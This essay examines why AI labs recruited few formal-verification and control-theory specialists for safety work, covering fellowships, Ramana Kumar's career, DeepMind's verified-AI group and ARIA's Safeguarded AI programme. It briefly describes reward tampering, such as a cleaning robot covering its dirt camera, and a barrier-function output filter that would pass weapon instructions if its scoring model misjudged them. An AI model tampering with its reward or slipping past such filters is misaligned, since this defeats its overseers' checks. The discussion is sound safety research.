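Fellowships let employers watch someone work for several months, which an interview cannot do, and this is why the organisations MATS interviewed used them to recruit. The programmes in turn affect who can enter the field. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. Its author completed a highly selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for others.

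Mentors shape the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic opened the program in 2025, mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, and more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. Fellows work for four months on empirical questions that match Anthropic's research priorities. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

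If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be 70 people. The true number is probably lower because some were still in the programme. But McAleese estimated that Anthropic had only 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety in 2025. Even 50 former fellows would exceed that estimate, so the choice of mentors could considerably affect the lab's mix of skills.

Applicants to the fellowship did not need a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience, and successful fellows had come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The main technical requirement was strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi, which listed five tracks for the January 2027 intake: safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. A proof engineer could have applied to several of these, although none was specifically for formal methods.

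In one of the security projects, fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Smart contracts are also a popular subject for formal verification, because they are short and mistakes in them are expensive. A mentor from that field might have asked the fellows to prove that a contract can never pay out more than its owner has deposited. The potential security mentors Anthropic named for its 2026 cohorts included Nicholas Carlini, best known for attacking machine-learning systems. The project fits the idea that fellows learn their mentors' methods, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic wanted to know how dangerous its models could be in an attacker's hands, which a proof about one contract would not have shown.

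Short fellowships may also put proof engineers at a disadvantage. At seL4's overall rate, a fellow could verify about 145 lines of code in four months, or about 480 at the faster rate its team expected for a second kernel. MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks in 2024, which is enough for 84 lines at the slower rate. Some employers wanted to replace fellowships with four-week work trials so that they could assess four or five times as many candidates. At the slower rate, a candidate could verify 33 lines in that time. An experimenter can get a publishable result in a few months, but a proof engineer who started from nothing might still be revising the specification when the mentor had to write the reference.

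Other employers told MATS that three months was already too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS has since announced a residency of 6 to 24 months, in which researchers can pursue their own ambitious agendas. That is long enough for a small verification project, though a resident would still need a mentor or employer who cared about the result.

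Fellowships are also a poor route into some of the labs' safety work. The people who build safety measures into products need to know the company's systems, and labs usually fill those posts with engineers they already employ. A formal-methods specialist working elsewhere in the company could transfer into one of these posts, but that option isn't open to outside academics such as a professor of logic.

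### The residency of November 2026

Anthropic's newest programme, the Anthropic Residency, is for people who have led ambitious technical work, such as professors in quantitative subjects, company founders and senior engineers, and requires no background in machine learning. Applications closed on 22 November 2026. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, the same range Anthropic had offered experienced alignment researchers earlier in the year. A professor of formal verification would be eligible, so the programme looks at first like strong evidence against this explanation.

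The details of the residency make it look more like retraining. Residents get an Anthropic mentor, talks and time to study modern machine learning. They work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers, although the lab tries to match problems to residents' interests and backgrounds. Jobmeerkat's copy of the British advertisement describes a move into "empirical AI safety research" and lists machine-learning publications and experience with large language models as useful extras.

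The programme's design is also in some tension with its rationale. Anthropic explained that being able to frame a research agenda matters more as models improve, and that senior people in quantitative fields often can already. This is close to MATS's description of a Connector. Yet Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, so the residents start by working on someone else's agenda. Perhaps Anthropic expects them to frame their own once they know the field. Six weeks is not much time to do that, though six months might be enough.

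The potential mentors include Sara Price, who came from data science; Ethan Perez, who came from machine learning; and Evan Hubinger, who previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its mathematical work on alignment. So people from more theoretical organisations do reach senior positions at Anthropic. But what a resident learns depends mostly on the mentor's current work, and all three lead teams that work on Anthropic's models.

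Anthropic has been retraining outsiders for years. Anthropic's *Resident*, an advertisement circulating by April 2024, offered 6 to 12 months with mentors to people from other fields who wanted to "grow as a machine learning researcher". In 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team* encouraged people who had never worked on modern machine learning to apply, and said that many of the lab's technical staff had joined without that experience. These programmes widened the range of people at the lab, but their stated purpose was to give those people the skills the lab already used.

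Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* programme is harder to reconcile with the idea that labs can recruit only people like their current staff. It invites experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law for four months, at $100,000 to $167,000. Applicants need a doctorate in one of these subjects or equivalent research experience, and fellows are supposed to use that expertise, for instance by identifying the important open problems in their field. As with weapons experts, Anthropic found a way to recruit from disciplines it wanted. But much of the work is designing evaluations and training tasks that measure or improve Claude's reasoning, so the fellows' expertise goes into the kind of test the lab already knows how to use.

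It is too early to say what the new residents will do, or whether their work will change the mix of methods at Anthropic. The mix would change if, for example, a verification researcher spent six months proving properties of the software that confines an AI agent and Anthropic then hired that person to continue. It would stay the same if the researcher ran experiments on model behaviour instead, though Anthropic would still gain a good researcher.

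### Mentors' fields and hires' fields

Recommendations can keep a team narrow for a long time even if its managers have no objection to other fields. Suppose a team fills 80% of its posts through recommendations by its own staff, who always recommend people from their own fields. It fills the other 20% from open applications, and 5% of those come from formal-methods specialists. If p is the share of specialists on the team, and the managers choose without regard to field, the share among new hires is

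0.8 × p + 0.2 × 5% = 0.8p + 1%.

With no specialists on the team, only 1% of new hires are specialists, although specialists make up 5% of open applicants. A team that hires 20 people a year would wait five years, on average, for its first one. If a tenth of the team were specialists, they would make up 9% of new hires. That team would hire specialists at nine times the rate of the first, even if both had the same applicants and the same opinion of formal methods.

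The numbers in this example are invented, and real recommendations often cross between fields. Still, if hiring channels kept the range of skills narrow, we would expect formal-methods specialists to have entered the labs mainly after retraining, with a fellowship or a reference from a safety researcher, and their later papers to be about experiments on models. Weak demand for formal methods would lead to much the same careers, so finding this pattern would not show which explanation is right.

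The mentors' fields provide a better test. Under this explanation, a programme that adds one respected formal-methods mentor should soon have fellows working on proofs, and the labs should hire some of them to continue that work, even if the labs' official agendas have not changed. If instead the labs had no use for these skills, those fellows would get offers only for the usual experimental jobs. The test would be clearest in an outside programme such as MATS, because a lab that appoints its own formal-methods mentor has probably already decided it wants the work.

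## What formal-methods and control specialists did inside the labs

Ramana Kumar, who had helped build a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, was working at DeepMind by June 2019. His career is the most fully documented public example of a formal-methods specialist doing safety work at a frontier lab. A few people with related training also worked at or for the labs, and from about 2017 DeepMind had a group that tried to prove properties of neural networks. Unlike job advertisements, these cases show what happened once a lab had people with these skills.

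### Ramana Kumar before DeepMind

Kumar began a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge in 2011. His Gates Cambridge scholarship profile, *Ramana Kumar*, gives his subject as mechanised logic. He put mathematics into a form that computers can check and built logical models of computer systems, usually to make the systems safer or more secure.

He submitted his thesis, *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016), in May 2015, and the university published it in February 2016. It addresses a gap in many proofs about programs, which don't cover the compiler. Even if someone proved that the corrected midpoint program always returns a number between lo and hi, a faulty compiler could still turn the subtraction in lo + (hi − lo) // 2 into an addition. The thesis presents a compiler for a programming language called CakeML, with a proof that extends down to the machine code. He ran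 the compiler on itself inside the theorem prover, so the finished compiler came with a proof too. The result depended on less unverified software than any earlier verified compiler. He also verified the core of a theorem prover, which decides whether each step of a proof is valid.

By October 2015 Kumar was lecturing on CakeML in Australia, as his slides, *CakeML* (2015), show. He already had links to AI safety. *New paper* (December 2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes him as a research associate and reports that he and MIRI's Benya Fallenstein had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute's profile of him, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, September 2016), puts the grant at $36,750.

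The grant was for applying formal verification to agents that rewrite themselves. Such an agent should adopt a new version of itself only if it can show that the new version will act safely. Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T, and write □φ for "T proves φ". To trust a successor that also reasons in T, the agent needs the principle

□φ → φ, for every safety claim φ.

In words, if the successor has proved that an action is safe, then the action is safe. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. An agent that trusted its successor in general could therefore prove that "flooding the building is safe". One partial solution is a sequence of systems in which T₁₀₀ trusts T₉₉, T₉₉ trusts T₉₈ and so on, but an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ runs out of systems after 100 successors. Kumar and Fallenstein worked on a more flexible version,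 which replaces the fixed numbers with a variable.

Their test case was Botworld, a grid on which robots can inspect, build, reprogram and destroy one another. The agent's sophisticated, untrusted "suggester" proposed an action, with a proof that the action was no worse than a default. A simple "verifier" then checked the proof and took the default if the proof failed. Omohundro's later gatekeeper works much the same way.

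In January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein reported in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it relied on. This was a lot of work for an agent that only controls a robot on a grid, and $36,750 would have paid for only a small part of it.

In the same slides, Kumar said more generally that proofs for AI were "premature" because its specifications were still unclear. He still thought highly reliable systems would eventually need a formal argument, and he suggested designing systems so that a safety question comes down to whether a small program is correct, as happens with the security of seL4. He called proofs premature more than two years before the earliest clear record of him at DeepMind, so the lab is unlikely to have talked him out of a verification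 agenda for AI.

### Kumar's papers at DeepMind and afterwards

The dates of his employment are uncertain. A reading list published with a June 2019 podcast interview gives his affiliation as DeepMind, as does *Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer*, the 2021 report of a workshop held that year. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues), a CakeML paper published in 2023, lists him as "unaffiliated". He had probably left DeepMind by then, although he may have written the paper outside his job.

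He began publishing on AI in 2019 while continuing his earlier work. An online bibliography, *Ramana Kumar*, lists 46 items from 2010 to 2024. Judging by their titles, all 25 from before 2019 are about logic, theorem proving or verified software. Of the 21 from 2019 onwards, 12 are about the behaviour, training or evaluation of AI systems, including one reprint, and the other nine are mostly about CakeML and related tools. None of the 12 AI titles suggests a machine-checked proof about an AI system.

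Several of the papers deal with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that rewards it. For example, a cleaning robot might cover the camera that detects dirt. One remedy, decoupled approval, is to ask the supervisor about an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out, so that an action can't corrupt the supervisor's judgement of it. Other papers use causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what it has an incentive to affect. A logician would be good at this mathematical work, but it analyses types of agent and does not certify a particular one.

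Kumar's later papers are closer to ordinary machine learning. They cover training models to solve word problems, explaining why some networks suddenly start to generalise late in training, and, in 2024, testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". A system can receive correct feedback throughout its training and still learn the wrong goal, if that goal earned the same feedback in every training situation. A verifier could in principle catch this by checking the trained system against the specification in new situations, but in practice nobody could do that for a large model.

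By July 2024 Kumar was working on formal verification again, this time for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In *Verifereum* (Kumar, 2024) he called Ethereum "a great domain for verification" because the platform is well specified, the programs are small, mistakes can lose large sums of money, and changing a program after release is costly. A language model resembles these programs only in that its mistakes can do serious damage. The project has since produced machine-checked definitions of the Ethereum machine and the Vyper programming language, according to Vyper's *Deep Verification*.

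Kumar's case counts against the strongest version of the scarcity explanation, because DeepMind had an expert in machine-checked proofs for at least two years and his papers show no sign of a project to verify its AI. The case fits the weak-demand explanation well, since he worked mainly on other things. It also fits the explanation that labs hired through personal networks. Before he joined, he had worked with MIRI, held a safety grant and spoken at a major AI safety conference, so safety researchers at DeepMind could have known him without reading a paper about compilers. His own judgement that proofs were premature may explain his choice of projects better than any of these three explanations.

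### DeepMind's robust and verified AI group

DeepMind once wanted verification. Pushmeet Kohli joined in about 2017 from Microsoft Research, where he had been a research director. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that he had realised after arriving how important it was to stress-test the lab's methods, and that the founders strongly supported this. He built a team around the problem. His doctorate was on optimisation, so he was not a proof-assistant specialist.

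By March 2019 the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group had seven named members. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham et al., 2019) set out the group's agenda, which was to search for the inputs on which a model fails worst, train models to satisfy a specification, and prove that they satisfy it for every permitted input. Kohli called his group and the technical AGI safety team "sister teams". His group worked on existing problems, while the AGI safety team worked on those expected from more powerful systems.

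The standard problem was image recognition. A change too small for a person to see can make a network label a sloth as a racing car. The group wanted to prove that no change up to a given size could alter the label.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

The group's best-known method, interval bound propagation, uses interval arithmetic to carry ranges through a network layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) represents each range by its centre and radius. At a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the method calculates the centre as usual but uses the absolute values of the weights for the radius, because uncertainty adds up whether the network adds or subtracts.

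In a simple example, an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Neuron A adds the pixels, and neuron B subtracts the second from the first. Each neuron then replaces any negative result with zero. The network computes the score A − B and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero.

```
             centre              radius             range
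A            0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0     0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2    0.8 to 1.2
B            0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2     0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2    0.0 to 0.4
A - B        1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8     0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4    0.4 to 1.2
```

The score stays above zero, so no permitted change can stop the network answering "cat". This one short calculation covers infinitely many images.

If the attacker can now change each pixel by up to 0.3, A ranges from 0.4 to 1.6. B would range from −0.4 to 0.8, but replacing negative results with zero makes its range 0 to 0.8. The method's lower bound on the score is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, because its true lowest score is 0.2. The proof fails because the method combined the lowest A with the highest B, although no single image produces both. The method can prove this network safe only for changes below 0.2, although the network is safe for changes below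 0.4.

Gowal and colleagues avoided much of this weakness by training networks to suit the method. They began with ordinary training, then slowly increased the size of the permitted changes and the penalty for poor worst-case results. By the end of training, the calculated ranges were close to the true ones. Each step needed only about two extra passes through the network. On a small network, one round of training took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a more elaborate method of provable training.

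In the table, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an image is "proved" if the researchers proved that the network labels it correctly under every permitted change.

| Test images | Permitted change to each pixel | Best earlier result, proved | Gowal and colleagues, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 10 types of object) | 8/255 | 21.8% | 32.0% |
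| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 types of object) | 1/255 | None | 6.1% |

The largest network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 17 million parameters. The ImageNet network had 8 million parameters but many more neurons. On ImageNet, the training that made proofs possible also cut the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 51% to 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3, released less than two years later, had 175 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network.

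### What became of the verification agenda

Kohli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that verification did not scale easily to modern networks. They also described a tighter method, which treats verification as a search for the largest possible violation of the specification and uses optimisation theory to put an upper limit on its size. Their testing methods found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Testing gave useful results on systems far too large for a proof, and such work is now common at the labs.

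Specifications were the other obstacle. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that "you can only verify what you can specify", and he considered specification a more critical problem than verification. A limit on changes to pixels is easy to write down, but he expected that finding a language to specify the behaviour of a system that can attempt almost any task would be much harder. Hatfield-Dodds made similar objections to provable safety five years later, but Kohli was running a verification group when he made his.

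By June 2019 Kohli also ran DeepMind's science programme, including its work on protein structure. The group was still active in 2021, or had been until recently, when a speaker at Los Alamos National Laboratory credited members of the "Robust and Verified AI team" with joint work on verifying networks that had previously been out of reach. DeepMind does not seem to have announced that the group had ended, but verification was not among its safety team's five priorities in 2026. At least one member, Jonathan Uesato, moved on to language models. He led the 2022 paper on word problems, which compared rewarding a model for its final answer with rewarding it for each step of its reasoning. Kumar was a co-author.

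The group's history shows that at least one lab wanted these skills and could staff the work. DeepMind found seven people, partly because verifying neural networks draws on optimisation and machine learning as well as on the rarer skill of writing machine-checked proofs. Kohli was also senior enough to start an agenda, which a newly hired proof engineer would not have been. The decline most likely happened because language models became too large for the methods and too general for the specifications. Kohli's new duties may also have contributed, but DeepMind has not published an explanation.

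### Irving, Dvijotham and Khlaaf

Geoffrey Irving worked on theorem proving at Google before he worked on alignment. He co-wrote DeepMath, a 2016 paper on training neural networks to select the known results a prover should use to prove a new theorem. Because this work already used machine learning, he did not have to change fields as completely as Kumar did. He later helped develop debate as an alignment method at OpenAI. Debate somewhat resembles proof checking, but a human judge is far less reliable than a proof checker. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he co-wrote the 2022 call *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Scalable Alignment Team wanted to make capable agents do what people want even when people find it hard to know what that is.

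Krishnamurthy Dvijotham is the clearest example of someone who kept using his original methods. His doctorate was on stochastic optimal control, the theory of choosing good actions for a system affected by random disturbances. At DeepMind he was a leading member of Kohli's group, and he could use those methods because the group had a verification agenda at the time. Finding the worst thing an attacker can do to a neural network is mathematically similar to finding the worst thing a disturbance can do to a machine, and the optimisation techniques carry over. Kumar worked at the same company, but mostly on problems where a proof assistant was not useful.

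Heidy Khlaaf had a doctorate in the formal verification of programs and had assessed safety-critical systems before she worked on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In 2022 she and several OpenAI staff published a hazard analysis for such models. In hazard analysis, which is also used for aircraft and nuclear plants, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and decide what to do about it. Their analysis included a way to grade how complex a specification a model could turn into working code. Khlaaf's training therefore directly affected the work, but the work produced judgements and tests rather than a proof that Codex was safe.

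These people came from different specialities, and their cases point to different explanations. Dvijotham's case suggests that specialists will use their methods when a lab has a suitable project. Khlaaf's suggests that a lab without such a project can still value the ways of thinking that formal training teaches. Irving and Kumar may have moved to alignment because they thought it mattered more, regardless of what their employers wanted.

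So few cases also can't show how many specialists were available. We know about these people because they published under their own names. Someone who offered to build a verification team and was refused would have left no public record, and neither would someone who turned a lab down. Labs also employed Lean specialists on their mathematics teams, but their work was not mainly about safety. The careers of Kumar, Irving and Khlaaf show that some specialists were willing to join. But a lab that wanted to verify even a 5,000-line program would have needed several proof engineers at the same time, and these careers don't show whether it could have hired them.

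### What control theory needs from a system

Dvijotham could use control theory on image classifiers because each had a fixed set of inputs and a clear definition of failure. Guarantees about a system that acts over time need more. Let x be the state of the system, u the action and f the rule that gives the next state:

next x = f(x, u).

An engineer also needs a barrier function h, like the one for the braking car. Suppose the controller can always choose an action that keeps h at 90% or more of its previous value. If h starts at 10, it is at least 9 after one step, at least 8.1 after two, and at least 10 × 0.9ᵗ after t steps. It can get close to zero but never go below it, so the system stays safe. The argument works only if the engineer knows f (at least within limits), can measure x, and can write down h.

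Language models do surprisingly well on this list. When a model writes text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and f adds that token to the end. So the dynamics are known exactly and the state is easy to measure. But there is no agreed formula for h, which would measure how close a half-written answer is to being harmful. The same paragraph on chlorine gas might suit a history lesson and be dangerous in a reply to someone planning an attack.

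An agent that uses a computer has a different set of gaps:

| Requirement | Braking car | Model writing text | Agent using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Yes, within limits | Yes; each step adds a token | Partly; software follows rules, but people and outside websites are unpredictable |
| Measurable state | Distance and speed | All the text so far | Partly; its own files, but not other people's plans or computers |
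| Defined safe set | Does not hit the obstacle | No agreed definition | For some rules, such as "never write outside this folder" |

In slides on verified AI, Seshia listed modelling the environment, including the people in it, as one of five main challenges. This is hard for a lab because it may know very little about the people using its model, even if it can inspect every weight.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing h. In 2024 Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue published CBF-LLM, which uses a barrier function to filter a language model's output. A second, smaller model scores the text as it grows, and that score is h. Before the main model adds a token, the filter removes any candidate that would lower the score too quickly. If an acceptable token is always available, the score stays above zero, by the same argument as before. But the guarantee applies only to the score, so if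 the smaller model gives a high score to instructions for making a weapon, the filter will let them through.

Control theorists have also studied how much a user's prompt can control a model's output. Aman Bhargava and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the control input and looked for short prompts that would produce a chosen next token. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make a model produce the actual next word of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. They could sometimes turn a very unlikely token into the most likely one. This is discouraging for safety engineers, because guarantees usually assume a limit on outside disturbances, and here a few words can have a very large effect.

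A control theorist can do work of this kind at a lab, but most of the difficulty is in making the score match what people mean by harm. That requires collecting examples, training a classifier and attacking it to find its mistakes. The labs' safety teams already employed people to do this, so a manager could reasonably have thought that another machine-learning engineer would help more than a control theorist.

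## Whether programmes that wanted such specialists could find them

The careers of Kumar, Irving and Khlaaf leave open whether a lab could have hired several proof engineers at once. Employers that clearly wanted such specialists are a better test. A search can fail because nobody qualified applies or because qualified people take better offers elsewhere. An employer can also hire specialists who know too little machine learning to do the work. Only the first problem is strictly scarcity, because an employer with enough money can outbid its rivals, and one with machine-learning engineers can pair them with the new specialists.

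### ARIA's theorists

ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, provides the fullest evidence because it had £59 million for the programme and recruited through a series of public calls. It gives grants to outside teams and employs only a few people on the programme itself, so most of the researchers it funds can keep their existing jobs.

| Call | People sought | Planned money | Planned awards | Outcome |
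|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, April 2024 | Mathematicians and logicians | Up to £3.5m in the first year | 10 to 16 | 22 projects |
| Software and interfaces, February 2025 | Developers with strong mathematics; interface designers | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams | All money for tooling committed by May 2026 |
| Machine-learning organisation, April and June 2025 | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | £1m for planning, then £18m | Up to 5 planning grants, then a single award | A handful of planning grants; no main award |
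| Cybersecurity, May 2026 | Experts in security, proof engineering and AI-assisted work | £20m | 3 to 6 teams, plus one team of attackers | Eight projects by October 2026 |

In the theory call, ARIA wanted people to design a mathematical language in which others would later write world models, specifications and proofs. It welcomed work on categorical systems theory, probabilistic programming, temporal logic and imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The 22 teams that ARIA announced included 58 people. Universities led 16 of the projects, including three at Oxford and two in Tallinn. The leaders of the other six worked independently or at small companies and research organisations. None of the 58 people gave a frontier lab as an affiliation.

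This was cheap by the labs' standards. If the agency kept to its budget, the average project received at most about £159,000 in the first year. At $1.30 to the pound, the whole £3.5 million would have paid about 11 of Anthropic's alignment researchers for a year.

Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is one example of the available expertise. It concerns supermartingale certificates, which do for systems that involve chance roughly what Lyapunov functions do for deterministic ones. In a simple version, the specialist assigns each state a number V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.02, the system has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

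The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 2p, plays a game that is fair or worse, and stops on reaching £1. If the gambler reached £1 more than 2% of the time, their average holding would be more than 2p, which is impossible in such a game. The hard part is finding a suitable V, and Giacobbe aimed for certificates that a computer could learn. At least four of the 22 projects dealt with learned certificates or verifying machine-learning models, so the agency found some people who worked in both fields.

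The response suggests that more than a few formal-methods researchers wanted to work on AI safety. However, the agency asked for much less than a lab would. It preferred people to give most of their time to the project, and would pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, but nobody had to resign a professorship or move to San Francisco. Some of the 58 would surely have refused a job at OpenAI. But a lab that wanted their work could also have offered grants, and £3.5 million would have been a small expense.

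Four people were each on two teams. That could be a sign of a small field, but ARIA also gave researchers a reason to work together by judging projects partly on how much they used one another's results.

A bigger limitation is that most of these people worked on the mathematics of modelling languages and were not proof engineers. The agency had told applicants not to propose building software yet, except as a small part of the theoretical work. Someone who can prove a new theorem about Petri nets (diagrams of how events in a system enable one another) may never have verified a program. The agency also seems to have expected a shortage of engineers who could use the theory once it existed. It invited makers of mathematics videos and interactive tutorials to apply, so that they could teach the more obscure ideas to more engineers and scientists.

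According to ARIA, seven of the 22 projects had closed by August 2026. These closures are poor evidence of staffing trouble, because the agency had planned a smaller second phase from the start, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million.

The software call was closer to ordinary recruitment. ARIA did not expect any one applicant to have all the skills it needed, from database design to checking proofs, and hoped to assemble them from several teams. It also expected some winners to start hiring only after they had the money, so it could commit its whole budget while a grant holder was still looking for a programmer who understood category theory. ARIA did commit all the money, which shows that it found credible teams but is much weaker evidence of how easily those teams filled their own vacancies.

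### The machine-learning organisation

The programme also needed people to train AI models that could draft world models and search for proofs. ARIA (2024) planned to fund a new organisation in Britain to do this, and said it strongly expected the organisation to be credibly able to attract world-class machine-learning researchers. ARIA also named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as the programme's scientific director.

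By April 2025 that expectation had become a requirement. ARIA also required strong governance and security, but it did not require formal-methods expertise for eligibility. Applicants had to explain how they would recruit top scientists and engineers and, if they had no full-time chief executive, how they would find one. In June, ARIA also asked for details of the people each team planned to hire, ideally with letters from them promising to join if the team was funded. So ARIA, which had just filled 22 theory projects, wanted the most reassurance about machine-learning talent.

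The programme had reason to worry about being outbid for staff. The winner would have had £18 million for two years and needed at least £3.6 million more from other funders. Together that is £21.6 million, or about $28 million at the same exchange rate, which comes to $14 million a year. That would pay 33 people at the middle of Anthropic's 2026 range for alignment researchers, with nothing left for computing power, offices or security. A realistic team would have been much smaller, or made up of people willing to take a large pay cut.

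A frontier lab, by contrast, already had the machine-learning staff and would have needed to add the logicians, whom the agency had found quickly and cheaply. Leading AI companies could apply for the £18 million themselves if they set up an affiliated British non-profit with its own board. But the sum was small for a large company and the non-profit would have been legally separate, so a lack of interest from the labs would not prove that they rejected the research.

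The organisation was never created. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably select no team. Ant, the agency's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

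Dalrymple attributed his prediction that no team would win to the falling value of the work, and did not mention any difficulty in recruiting. The agency's next step fits that explanation, since it moved the £18 million to its tools for modelling and proof, almost matching the £19.6 million it had already announced for theory and software. His prediction could still reflect doubts about the candidates. The agency had warned in April that it might fund nobody if it lacked confidence in the applicants, and he probably knew several of them, because it had offered each planning team at least two meetings with him and Bengio.

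Nora Ammann, who later took over as programme director, gave another reason in the revised plan of May 2026. ARIA had hoped that countries would agree to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers. It now thought such an agreement was less likely to come in time, and decided to focus on making society more resilient. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that it could no longer assume the most dangerous models would be kept from the public.

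The episode therefore gives little support to the scarcity explanation. If the agency had been unable to find formal-methods specialists, cancelling the machine-learning work and giving the money to formal methods would have made little sense.

### Proof engineers for cybersecurity

The cybersecurity call is the best test of the supply of proof engineers, because ARIA wanted finished software with machine-checked proofs. Each "Blue Team" works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies a component for six weeks, a separate team of attackers tries to break it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

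The agency expected a typical team to have only two to four people, so the whole round needed perhaps a few dozen specialists. At the seL4 project's rate of 435 lines per person-year, four people would verify about 200 lines in six weeks. The agency's figure for seL4, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, would lower that to about 160. Either amount is very little for a component meant to protect critical infrastructure, so the plan depended on AI doing most of the proof work.

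These teams had enough money to compete with the labs for staff. The agency offered each about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and estimated that computing would cost up to £200,000 per cycle. Over 15 months, a team would complete about eight cycles. For a £3 million award, that gives

£3.0 million − 8 × £0.2 million = £1.4 million for everything else.

Divided among two to four people, the grant comes to between £350,000 and £700,000 each, or £280,000 to £560,000 a year. This has to cover overheads as well as salaries, and a university might not allow salaries that high. A start-up could pay them, so an applicant would not necessarily have lost its best people to a frontier lab.

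ARIA planned to fund three to six Blue Teams and found enough qualified applicants to exceed that target. By October 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of £2.5 million each would use up the entire £20 million before ARIA paid any attackers, so it probably made some smaller awards or added money.

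The call was still open in November, as planned, since ARIA had said in May that it would accept further applications until the end of the year. ARIA thought that strong teams would probably combine expertise in security, proof engineering and AI-assisted work, and it set up a platform where people with one of these skills could look for partners with the others. Such a platform would be useful mainly if proof engineers existed but did not know the right security engineers, which fits better with the explanation based on hiring channels.

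When Ammann became director, ARIA said it would also hire a new technical specialist for its own team. By October the team included Agustín Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead. He has a doctorate in computer science, had been a researcher at Oxford, and works on problems that involve both formal verification and machine learning. The job titles differ, so he may not have filled that vacancy, but the agency did find someone with both skills within months. It was well placed to do so because its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led a DARPA programme that used formal methods to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers, and would have known many people in the field.

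### A much lower offer

The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit that wanted to speed up formal verification with AI, had much less to offer. Helia advertised the foundation's research scientist post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scientist would work with Max Tegmark and his colleagues, either remotely or near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The advertisement is undated, but it cites the guaranteed safe AI paper, so it must be from 2024 or later.

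The foundation reversed the labs' usual priorities. It wanted strong programmers with significant experience in formal verification, ideally a doctorate or extensive work in the field, but they only had to like machine learning. This greatly enlarges the pool of possible applicants. In the invented example used earlier, only 30 of 3,000 proof experts also knew machine learning well and would change jobs. If one in ten of all 3,000 would change jobs, an employer that does not require knowledge of machine learning could choose from 300 people.

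But the foundation also wanted someone who believed that AGI was not many decades away and that current approaches to safety might be inadequate. Many good proof engineers have no firm view on either question, and some would disagree. A candidate who agreed could earn much more at a frontier lab.

The foundation offered $70,000 to $180,000 a year, while the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers was $280,000 in 2024 and $350,000 in 2026. Specialists with no machine-learning experience might not have been hired by Anthropic, so the comparison applies mainly to people with both skills. They could have given up several hundred thousand dollars a year by choosing the foundation.

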